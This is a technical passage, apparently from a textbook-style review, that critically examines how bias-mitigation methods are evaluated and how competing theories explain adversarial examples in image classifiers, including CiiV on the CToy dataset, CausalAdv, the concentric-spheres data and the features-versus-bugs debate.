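Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty by training several candidates and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. If the validation pictures are confounded like the training pictures, this favours classifiers that use colour. Suppose one candidate classifies small shapes by colour and scores 95%, while another ignores colour but misclassifies 6% of the shapes and scores 94%. The developer keeps the first, although its worst-group accuracy is 75% and the second's is 94%.

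Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, call the ratio of these two numbers, here 1.25, the "Price of Unawareness". It is the best worst-group accuracy among all candidates divided by the worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the highest validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, several methods designed to reduce bias were no better than ordinary training when the researchers selected settings by validation accuracy. Stopping training early can cause the same problem. For part of training, their network improved on birds with unusual backgrounds but got worse on the others, so its average validation accuracy fell as it became less biased.

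Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) warn in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* that a method tuned on the test distribution can succeed by exploiting the bias it is supposed to overcome. A Colored MNIST score above 75% can arise this way. The three researchers also found the methods they tested highly sensitive to the choice of tuning set. A fair evaluation therefore requires developers to report which images they used for tuning and to reserve at least one confounding strength for the final test.

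Ordinary training needs to be tuned as carefully as the new method it is compared with. If researchers tune only the new method thoroughly, part of its advantage may come from the tuning. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites evidence that ordinary training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning, and holds that a benchmark is useful only if ordinary training fails on it.

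Another fault is to train each network only once, because networks trained on the same data can differ with their random starting weights and the order of the pictures. The Waterbirds result of 46.4% has a spread of 6.9 points. If that is a standard deviation and a competing method varies as much, five runs of each can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. Eulig and colleagues averaged over five choices of factor values but kept the starting weights fixed, so their error estimates leave out the variation those weights cause.

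The methods being compared often receive different information about colour. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, needs a group label for every training picture. Other methods use group labels only to choose settings, and some use none. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its eight competitors into these three categories, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a group-label column to its results table. Labelling generated images takes no extra work, so it is easy to give the labels to one method and forget to give them to another.

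Methods that use bias labels do not always score higher than those that don't. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, Group DRO, which uses these labels, scored 88.5% on CelebA, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. On their Biased MNIST, where seven properties such as digit colour, position and background are each linked to the digit, Group DRO scored 27.2% and ordinary training 42.0%. Another method that received no bias labels scored 56.6%. Comparisons are still fair only between methods that need the same kind of labels, because a developer who has no colour labels cannot use a method that needs them.

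## Testing the theory that adversarial attacks exploit confounding

Tang and colleagues built CToy to demonstrate their theory that attackers fool a network by changing confounded features. Because the dataset is designed with a known confounded feature, an experimenter can check whether an attack changes it.

The argument starts from the confounding effect, $P(Y\mid X)-P(Y\mid do(X=x))$, where $X$ is the whole picture and $Y$ is the network's prediction. An attacker who wants the wrong answer $\hat y$ looks for the change $\delta$, within a budget $\mathcal{D}_\epsilon$, that solves

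$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{D}_\epsilon}P(Y=\hat y\mid X=x+\delta).$$

A permitted change may not alter what the picture shows, so $P(Y=\hat y\mid do(X=x+\delta))$ stays constant. Tang and colleagues conclude that every attacker is in effect solving

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{D}_\epsilon}\;P(Y=\hat y\mid X=x+\delta)-P(Y=\hat y\mid do(X=x+\delta)),$$

which means maximising the confounding effect.

### Is the conclusion true by definition?

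The last step is only arithmetic, because subtracting a quantity that does not depend on $\delta$ cannot change which $\delta$ is best. Suppose a network gives a triangle a 2% probability of being a square, and an attack raises this to 95%. If the causal probability is zero throughout, the difference between the network's probability and the causal probability rises from 0.02 to 0.95. Subtracting any other constant would give the same $\delta$, so the equivalence does not explain why the network fails.

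What $Y$ stands for determines whether the difference measures confounding. The table gives the difference for a CToy picture of a triangle and the answer "triangle".

| Meaning of $Y$ | $P(Y\mid X=x)-P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ |
|---|---|
| Output of the trained network | 0 |
| Label from an annotator who looks at the picture | 0 |
| Label that the program fixes before drawing | $1-\frac13=\frac23$ |

A trained network's output depends only on the picture it receives, not on whether somebody found or made that picture. Tang and colleagues state that $Y$ is the prediction. If so, the confounding effect is zero for every picture, attacked or not. The confounder influenced the training data and, through them, the network's weights, but the weights are fixed by the time of the attack. The same reasoning applies to an annotator who judges by the picture alone. In the last row, overwriting the picture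 doesn't change the label, so the causal probability is the share of triangles in the dataset. The confounding effect is nonzero here, but it is the same whether the blocks are blue or green, so it does not measure reliance on colour.

The argument makes more sense if $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$ means the output of an ideal classifier that uses only causal features. The difference then compares the actual network with the ideal one. But every successful attack would then count as a confounding effect, even an attack on a network that learned plain black-and-white triangles and squares and fitted the boundary between them badly, so the theory would be true by definition. Tang and colleagues are aware of this kind of problem, since they reject an earlier definition of fragile features as circular for relying on adversarial examples.

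Testing the theory requires identifying the confounded feature without running an attack. In CToy, the program that generates the images makes block colour the confounded feature. The theory can then be tested by checking its prediction that attacks on an ordinary network should work by changing colours and not shapes.

Photographs do not allow such a clear prediction. Tang and colleagues attacked a network trained with their own method on CIFAR-10, which kept 55.62% accuracy when the attacker aimed for the most likely wrong class and 74.37% when the attacker aimed for the least likely one. They suggest that similar classes are easier to confuse because they share confounders. However, similar classes such as cats and dogs also share shapes, so a network that used only shape could show the same pattern.

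### The attack on the coloured shapes

Tang and colleagues attacked CToy with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the network's error changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any total change above a set limit, and repeats. They set the limit at 128/255 for each value so that every attack would succeed.

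They compared an ordinary network with one trained using their method, Causal intervention by instrumental Variable (CiiV). On the ordinary network, the attacks mainly altered colours and barely changed the shapes. The attacks turned the blue blocks in triangle pictures and the red blocks in circle pictures green, the squares' colour, and turned entire pictures of squares red, the circles' colour. On the CiiV network, the attacks altered the shapes and left the overall colours mostly unchanged.

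Painting squares in the circles' colour would not help an attacker fool a network that ignored colour, so the pictures are good evidence that the ordinary network had learned which colour goes with which class. Tang and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, that the experiment verifies their theory of adversarial examples and proves that CiiV prevents a network from learning confounding effects.

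The size of the budget is a problem for that conclusion. If the blocks have full-strength colours, a blue block has the RGB values (0, 0, 255). The usual budget of 8/255 can change it at most to something like (8, 8, 247), which is still plainly blue. To make green exceed blue, the attacker needs a change of 128 in both channels, which gives (0, 128, 127), and the chosen budget is just large enough to allow this.

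An attack with a budget of 128/255 can also erase a shape. It can turn white pixels into 127 and black pixels into 128, which makes the outline of a white triangle on a black background disappear. When Tang and colleagues raised the budget on CIFAR-10 photographs from 8/255 to 96/255, they wrote that no valid defence should survive, since the attacker could then erase all the causal features. Bold shapes are harder to erase than the content of 32×32 photographs, but the CToy budget is even larger, and it violates the assumption that permitted changes leave the content of the picture alone. If the attack on the CiiV network turned a triangle into a square, the network was right to answer "square", and Tang and colleagues would call the change "poisoning" and place it outside their theory.

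Visible blocks are also the wrong kind of confounder for testing the theory, which Tang and colleagues limit in an appendix to fragile local patterns. They exclude meaningful objects, such as a keyboard that often appears beside a monitor, because an attacker may not add or remove them. By the same rule, an attacker may not turn a blue block green. CToy shows that networks can learn a visible confounded feature, but it doesn't show whether faint textures in photographs work the same way.

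The evidence is also limited to a few example pictures. Tang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the two networks on CToy or how often the attacks changed each feature, so readers can't tell how typical the examples are. They also didn't train a network on a version with randomly coloured blocks, which would have shown whether vulnerability to the attacks depends on the correlation between colour and class.

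### Measuring which pixels an attacker needs

Pictures of attacks can mislead, because PGD may change many pixels that have little influence on the prediction. A better measurement would restrict the attacker to one part of the picture and count how often the attack still succeeds. The program that draws CToy knows where the shape and the blocks are, so it can save a mask of each region along with the picture. A network that relies on one feature alone should give these results at a large budget:

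| Pixels the attacker may change | Network that follows colour | Network that follows shape |
|---|---|---|
| Existing blocks | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Shape and a narrow band around it | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| Rest of the background | Attack succeeds by painting new patches | Attack fails unless there is room to draw another shape |

The band is necessary because an attacker can move an outline by changing the background next to it. All three colour channels of a pixel in this region should change by the same amount. Otherwise the attacker could tint the shape, and a network that follows colour would fail there too. The background needs its own row because painting a whole picture red, as happened to the squares, works mostly through pixels outside the shape and the blocks.

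One block has 16 pixels, while a square 30 pixels wide has 900, so a limit on the change per pixel gives the attacker far more power over the larger region. The experimenter should therefore repeat the attack on the same number of randomly chosen pixels in each region. The success rate should count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack. With about 1,000 such pictures, chance can move a rate near 50% by about three percentage points either way.

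Running the attack at several budgets from 8/255 to 128/255 would also help. If an attacker who may change every pixel fools the network in most pictures at 8/255, but one who may change only the blocks needs 128/255, then colour would explain what the network had learned but not why it was vulnerable to faint changes. If changes to the blocks alone account for nearly all the successful attacks at 8/255, that would support Tang and colleagues much more strongly than their pictures do.

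### CiiV: random masks as an instrument

The second half of the CToy experiment depends on CiiV, which is meant to remove the influence of unobserved confounders. The method borrows the idea of an instrumental variable from economics. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) illustrates this idea with the effect of education on earnings. Ability and family background influence both, so simply comparing the earnings of more and less educated people is misleading. Living near a college makes people more likely to study but presumably does not raise their earnings in any other way. Differences in earnings associated with living near a college therefore reveal the effect of education.

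An instrument $R$ has to be independent of the confounder $C$ and may influence the outcome $Y$ only through $X$. Tang and colleagues explain the principle with a linear model,

$$x=w_{cx}c+w_{rx}r+b_x,\qquad y=w_{xy}x+w_{cy}c,$$

where $b_x$ is the part of $x$ that depends on neither $c$ nor $r$. Let $w_{xy}=2$, $w_{cy}=3$ and $w_{cx}=w_{rx}=1$, and let $c$ and $b_x$ have variance 1. If $r$ stays constant, a regression of $y$ on $x$ gives a slope of $2+\frac32=3.5$, because large values of $x$ tend to come with large values of $c$. Now increase $r$ by 1 and leave $c$ and $b_x$ alone. Then $x$ rises by 1 and $y$ by 2, and their ratio,

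$$\frac{y_{r_i}-y_{r_j}}{x_{r_i}-x_{r_j}}=w_{xy}=2,$$

is the causal effect.

For images, the instrument is a random mask modelled on the eye, which sees more detail at the centre of its gaze. The mask keeps the pixels near a chosen centre and deletes a growing share of those farther away. The program uses nine centres per image. It also changes the brightness randomly and averages $N$ such draws, with $N=3$ by default.

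Tang and colleagues assume that the causal part of the network's response grows in proportion to the share $\alpha_r$ of pixels that the mask keeps, while the confounded part does not. If $D$ is the full causal response and $k$ the confounded part, the response to a masked picture is $\alpha_r D+k$. During training, CiiV adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each pair of masks,

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{r_j}Y[x_{r_i}]-\alpha_{r_i}Y[x_{r_j}]\right\rVert .$$

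In practice the penalty applies to the network's internal features. Substituting the assumed response shows what it does:

$$\alpha_{r_j}(\alpha_{r_i}D+k)-\alpha_{r_i}(\alpha_{r_j}D+k)=(\alpha_{r_j}-\alpha_{r_i})\,k.$$

The causal part cancels and the confounded part remains, so the network can reduce the penalty by making $k$ smaller. But the factor in front of $k$ is zero when both masks keep the same share of pixels, and the published settings come close to that. Under the mask formula, a mask centred in the middle of a 32×32 picture keeps about 95.5% of the pixels, and one centred near a corner keeps about 94.5%. The penalty on $k$ therefore has a weight of only about 0.01, while a difference between the responses to two masks has a weight of about 0.95. In practice, CiiV mostly trains the network to respond the same way regardless of which few pixels are missing.

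The analogy with education also fails in an important way. In the linear model, $k$ reaches the outcome without passing through $x$, so changing $r$ does not affect $k$. A network receives everything through the picture, including the confounding pattern, so the mask covers parts of that pattern too. To deal with this, Tang and colleagues assume that larger structures survive different masks but faint local patterns do not. CToy's blocks do not fit this assumption. If the experimenters used their usual settings, even a block in the corner farthest from the mask's centre would keep about ten of its 16 pixels on average, and its colour would be easy to see. It is therefore unclear why the CiiV network would have stopped using colour, and without a test on colour-randomised pictures we cannot be sure how far it did.

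Kim and colleagues chose another instrument, the difference between a network's internal features for an adversarial example and for the original picture. They do not identify the confounders, and they consider the origin of adversarial examples unexplained. A problem with this instrument is that it will probably depend on any confounded pattern the network relies on, because the attacker computes the change to the picture from the network and the original picture. *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* nevertheless continues the approach, using instrumental variables to stop networks from learning fragile features.

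### How robust CiiV was

Tang and colleagues evaluated CiiV on photographs with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning to the network. They used ResNet-18 and compared CiiV with ten-step adversarial training and with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the picture and here combines ten trials. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | mini-ImageNet, unaltered | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
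|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.42 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44 | 40.10 | 75.02 | 52.15 | 6.93 | 45.82 |
| CiiV | 86.89 | 43.23 | 82.48 | 49.18 | 8.73 | 46.08 |
| Adversarial training | 83.94 | 43.18 | 55.46 | 49.79 | 13.52 | 31.92 |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35 | 54.21 | 78.97 | 42.85 | 19.30 | 39.72 |

Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, CiiV matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but did clearly worse on mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. CiiV was designed to avoid using adversarial examples, and it achieved these results without them. Combining CiiV with adversarial training gave the best results.

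The $\ell_2$ result looks too good. A ResNet-18 trained with CiiV scored 82.48% under this attack, only 4.4 points below its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In late 2020, the highest accuracy under the same attack on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, was 80.53%, achieved by a far larger network trained with additional data. The only ResNet-18 among the robust entries scored 67.68%. Either CiiV was a remarkable advance or the attack did not work properly on this kind of network.

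One plausible reason it might not is that CiiV makes random choices each time it processes a picture. An attacker computes how to change the pixels using one set of random choices, but the network may then classify the picture using another, for which the change is less effective. Attackers can correct for this by averaging their computation over many random draws, but Tang and colleagues do not mention doing so.

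Their own results for different amounts of averaging inside CiiV are consistent with this problem:

| Random draws averaged ($N$) | Unaltered CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.44% | 57.25% |
| 2 | 85.84% | 48.36% |
| 3 | 86.89% | 43.23% |
| 4 | 87.71% | 40.14% |
| 5 | 88.29% | 37.87% |

As the network averages more draws, it becomes less random and its accuracy under attack falls, possibly because randomness hinders the attacker. Tang and colleagues instead argue that less averaging distorts the picture more and so suppresses more of the confounding patterns. Heavy noise during training may also make a network less sensitive to small changes, with or without confounders. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter could keep $N=1$ and let the attacker average over 1, 10 and 100 draws. If accuracy stayed near 57%, the robustness would be real. If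 it fell sharply, much of the reported figure would be due to the attacker's difficulty with randomness.

Tang and colleagues checked for several common faults. Repeated attacks were stronger than single-step ones, accuracy stopped falling after about 100 steps, and PGD with a large enough budget reduced it to zero. They also tried attacks that do not use gradients. Even at 16/255, the most effective of these lowered CiiV's accuracy only from 86.89% to 85.60%. These checks show that the attacker's gradients were of some use, but a network that is hard to attack only because of its randomness could pass all of the checks.

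Even if the robustness is real, the causal penalty contributed only part of it. On CIFAR-100, the random masks and brightness changes alone gave 18.32% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ version of AutoAttack, and the complete method gave 23.05%. Ordinary training scored zero, so about four fifths of the gain came without the penalty. Tang and colleagues count the masks as an approximation of the causal method, but "ordinary data augmentation" describes them equally well.

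No one seems to have independently re-evaluated CiiV, so its figures are best read as its developers' own results from 2021. The adversarially trained network they used for comparison was also not especially strong. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for ten-step adversarial training of a similar small network at 8/255, compared with the 43.18% that Tang and colleagues got. At 32/255 the same method scored 11.48%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so 128/255 is a very large budget.

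By 2026 the best results were far higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, that RobustBench listed for $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, and 93.6% on unaltered images. Many of these networks are much larger than a ResNet-18, so the gap may not be due to training methods alone. All 98 models were adversarially trained, so none of these results came from removing confounders without using adversarial examples.

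### A different graph in CausalAdv

Another group reached a similar conclusion about adversarial examples from a different causal graph. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of a picture into content and style. The two are independent, both influence the picture, and only content influences the label:

$$\text{style}\rightarrow\text{picture}\leftarrow\text{content}\rightarrow\text{label}.$$

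In this graph, style and label have no common cause. They become correlated only when we condition on the picture, because two arrows meet there, as in selection bias. Suppose 1s need little ink and 8s need a lot, and pen thickness is independent of the digit. Among pictures with the same amount of ink, those drawn with a thick pen are then more likely to show a 1. Thickness therefore helps predict the digit for somebody who knows only the amount of ink, but it adds nothing for somebody who can see the whole picture and read the digit.

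The correlation in this graph should therefore vanish for an ideal classifier if the pictures show their content clearly. It can matter for a network that extracts only part of the available information, but then the failure has as much to do with how the network learned as with the causal structure. The graph also does not describe CToy, where colour and shape are correlated even without conditioning on the picture. Both groups blame spurious correlation but mean different things by it. If the blocks had random colours, the confounding that Tang and colleagues describe would disappear from CToy, but the graph in *CausalAdv* would fit the new pictures better than the old ones.

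The two groups also disagree about what an attacker may change. The *CausalAdv* argument splits the prediction into parts,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s),$$

where $s$ is a style. Drastic changes of style are visible and therefore not allowed, so the attacker has to exploit the association between style and label in the last factor. Turning a blue block green would be a change of style, and the CToy attack would not qualify.

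The method built on this graph extends adversarial training. It trains the main classifier on adversarial examples and adds a second, linear classifier that must predict the label from the style of both original and attacked pictures. Without being given style labels, the method treats the part of the network's internal representation that the main classifier ignores as style. It is hard to check whether this is correct with photographs, but with CToy one could test whether the supposed style predicts the colour of the blocks.

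Setting the weights of the style term and of another term for unaltered pictures to zero leaves ordinary adversarial training, so it is easy to measure what these additions contribute. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the additions raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.58% to 51.56%. A second version, based on TRADES, a different form of adversarial training, improved from 52.46% to 54.09%. An attack adapted to the method was only slightly more successful than the usual one, reducing a smaller network's accuracy to 51.68% rather than 51.82%. The additions therefore seem to help a little, but the experiments do not show that they do so by removing a spurious correlation, since an extra classifier could improve training for other reasons.

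### Does the causal language do any work?

The same doubt applies to any defence that uses a causal graph to motivate an extra term in the loss. It came up in the review of an earlier paper, *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020). The paper models a picture as the effect of its class $Y$, possible manipulations $M$ such as shifting or rotating, and other causes $Z$ such as handwriting style. It defines a valid attack as an intervention on $M$ that leaves $Y$ and $Z$ unchanged. Its network learns to generate pictures from all three variables and classifies a new picture by finding the class that best explains it.

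NeurIPS accepted the paper, but the meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020) called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative". The meta-reviewer thought the paper would lose nothing without its causal notions, because do(·) in this model is the same as ordinary conditioning, and the paper never used the model for a true intervention or a counterfactual. Without those notions, the model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a few random variables and rebuilds them. The meta-reviewer also suspected that the network seemed robust only because its accuracy was low to begin with, below 50% on CIFAR-10.

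Zhang, Zhang and Li agree with part of the criticism. No arrow leads into $M$ in their model, so setting it to zero and observing that it is zero give the same probabilities. They defend the causal view on the grounds that it shows which variables an attacker can set and which relationships survive the attack. Shifting a digit changes $M$ but not the way class and shift together produce a picture. At test time, the network can therefore adjust only the parts that deal with manipulation. This adjustment clearly improved accuracy on shifted handwritten digits, including vertical shifts after the network had adjusted only to horizontal ones. Without it, the model was only slightly better than an ordinary network. An ordinary network trained on one kind of shift became worse at handling the other.

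The distinction between seeing and setting would also matter if manipulation and class were correlated in training. If all the sevens in the training data were on the left, for example, conditioning on position would favour "seven" for any digit on the left, but an attacker who moves a digit there breaks the correlation. Zhang, Zhang and Li allow for such data and leave the correlation out of their model for this reason. The causal graph justifies this choice, although an engineer might have made it by intuition.

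Replacing every do(·) with ordinary conditioning shows whether the causal notation affects a calculation. For the colours in the triangle example, the probability of a triangle changes from a third to 80%. With the attack formula of Tang and colleagues, the attacker finds the same $\delta$ with or without the causal term. CiiV's masks and its penalty for inconsistent responses would also work without any mention of confounders. The causal theory does add one substantive claim, that a network should become easier to attack as the confounding in its training data grows. Tang and colleagues had a suitable dataset for testing this, but they trained on only one confounding strength.

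## Control datasets and rival explanations of adversarial examples

CToy allows a direct test of whether confounding is the only cause of adversarial examples. An experimenter makes a second version of the dataset in which each block is equally likely to be blue, green or red, whatever the class, and trains the same kind of network on each version. The experimenter then runs the same attack on both networks, with a small budget such as 8/255, using pictures that they classified correctly beforehand. If the attack succeeds on the network trained with random colours, there is another cause, because that network had no confounded features to learn.

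A classifier can in principle resist such an attack by using shape alone. When the shapes are white on black, every triangle differs from every square by the full brightness range in at least one pixel. If each pixel in both images changes by less than half that range, about 127/255, the triangle and the square cannot become the same picture.

The attack could also fail on both networks, because a blue block is still plainly blue after a change of 8/255. The comparison would then be a weak test of the theory, and the experimenter would need a fainter confounded feature. This could be a different striped pattern for each class that changes every pixel by at most 4/255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can erase one pattern and draw another.

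Tang and colleagues did not run this control on CToy, but Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave each picture a red or green tint by slightly raising all the values in one colour channel. They tinted most pictures from five of the classes red and most from the other five green, and varied the ratio of pictures that followed this rule to pictures that broke it. At 1:1, the tint carried no information about the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and attacked it on test pictures with the same link between tint and class as in training.

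The networks were more accurate under attack when the link between colour and class was stronger. The accuracy gap between the strongest link and no link was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered pictures. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with lighting instead of colour. A likely reason is that a small perturbation can't easily remove a tint that covers the whole picture. A network that can still detect the tint effectively has only five classes to choose from, so the attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for.

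This contradicts the general claim that spurious correlations make networks easier to attack, but it does not refute the narrower theory of Tang and colleagues, which concerns faint local patterns. CIFAR-10 also has unknown spurious correlations, so even the 1:1 version had some confounding.

### Two spheres with nothing to confound

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses data with no confounded feature. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, usually in 500 dimensions. Each point is labelled, without error, by the sphere it lies on. The points are spread evenly in all directions, so only distance from the centre carries information about the class.

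The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, which cannot change the true class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average of 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

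A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network is right everywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. Suppose instead that 250 of the coefficients are 1.1 and 250 are 0.4, so that all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its sum is close to $0.5\cdot1.1+0.5\cdot0.4=0.75$, well below 1. The errors cancel, and the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use gives an error rate of about $2\cdot10^{-20}$. An attacker only needs to shift length into the first group until it holds 86% of the total, which takes a step of about 0.4.

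Actual training produced a similar result. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, but the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$. When the researchers supplied new points throughout training, all the coefficients were correct and there were no adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any model. If a classifier has accuracy $p\geq 0.5$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

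$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole. In many dimensions, however, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. At $n=500$, an error rate of 1% puts the average point within about 0.10 of an error. To double this distance, the error rate has to fall to about one in 600,000. Sixty networks with three different architectures came close to the limit.

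This is a clear counterexample to the claim that all adversarial examples come from confounding, but it is less certain how much it explains about pictures. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone would have allowed the network to be much more robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere argument probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

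Even on the spheres, the vulnerability depends on the learning method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) classifies points by their distances to other points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. If the outer sphere has a radius of 1.3, a point on it is about 1.64 from inner points and about 1.84 from other outer points. Linking all points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated, and a small change to a test point does not alter this. The paper argues that a modest amount of data is enough for an almost perfect and robust classifier.

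*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) links adversarial examples in photographs to the mistakes networks make on pictures with random noise. If noise often leads to an error, there must be errors near the original picture, and an attacker can search for the nearest one. This does not explain why the network fails on noisy pictures.

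### Fragile features that predict the class

A different explanation is that attackers change features which are useful for classifying ordinary pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y=\pm1$, the feature is useful if $E[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

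$$E\left[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]$$

is also positive, where $\delta$ ranges over all permitted changes. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but loses its positive correlation with the label under attack.

To show that such features exist, the researchers built training sets whose labels looked wrong. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different target class, then labelled it with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

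| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet has nine broad classes of animals, so guessing would give about 11% accuracy, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. In those training sets, everything visible in a picture pointed to the class before its label in the fixed order, so a network that had learned from this would have got nearly every test picture wrong. With random target classes, a small change could also have made a robust feature slightly predictive of the new label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this risk was one of their main reasons for using the fixed order.

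Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained (robust) network and a random picture, and changed the picture until it produced nearly the same internal features in that network as a chosen training picture. They gave the result the chosen picture's label. Whatever the robust network ignored came from the random starting picture, so it was unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, for $\ell_2$ attacks with two budgets.

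| Training | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much harder to attack, so the data contribute to the vulnerability. At the larger budget, training on the filtered images gave less than a third of the robustness of adversarial training. The filtered images also depend on what one robust network happened to learn, so we cannot use them to identify the removed features.

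A feature can be fragile, confounded, or both. CToy's blocks are confounded, but a colour that survives a change of 8/255 is robust at that budget. A faint texture from an animal's fur would be fragile but not confounded, since the fur is part of the animal. A faint texture from a camera used mostly for one class would be both. The relabelling experiment does not distinguish the two textures, because both predict the label on ordinary test pictures. To separate them, a designer could add a faint pattern to generated shapes and test the network on pictures where the pattern no longer matches the class.

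### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers do not need generally useful features. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks from different random starting weights. He then searched for image changes that made the first network predict the target class while the other ten still gave the right answer. A change that exploits a generally useful feature should affect all the networks, so this search favours quirks of the first one.

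At a budget of 8/255, his attack fooled the first network in 98.6% of cases, and ordinary PGD fooled it in 99.6%. But only 0.8% of his altered pictures transferred, meaning that they also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of PGD's.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class in the order as the target. A network trained on PGD pictures scored 23.7% on the ordinary test set, while one trained on his pictures scored 2.5%, worse than guessing. The second network had learned from the visible content, since it labelled 75.9% of ordinary test pictures as the next class, as its training labels had taught it to do.

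Nakkiran's second example is a dataset of all-black or all-white squares with slight pixel noise, in which 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its classification of almost all test pictures. To memorise wrong labels, the network has to classify nearly identical pictures differently, which leaves errors close to every other picture. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

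Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that correcting faults such as overfitting will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as networks also learn useful but fragile features, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They pointed out that networks trained on the squares are vulnerable only when there is label noise or overfitting. They also thought the attacks that did not transfer supported their view, because new networks learned nothing about the original classes from the pictures that did not fool them.

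The two sides agree on most of the facts. Nakkiran writes that standard PGD finds features, while other methods can find plenty of "bugs". Neither experiment measures how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from features and how much from bugs.

So if attacks succeeded against the CToy network trained on random colours, that would not identify the cause. Overfitting to wrong labels, the mechanism in the squares, is less likely in CToy because its labels contain no errors. An experimenter could test for it by adding 10% random label errors to the colour-randomised version and attacking the network at several stages of training. If attacks began to work only as the network memorised the wrong labels, overfitting would be the probable cause.

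### When features interfere inside the network

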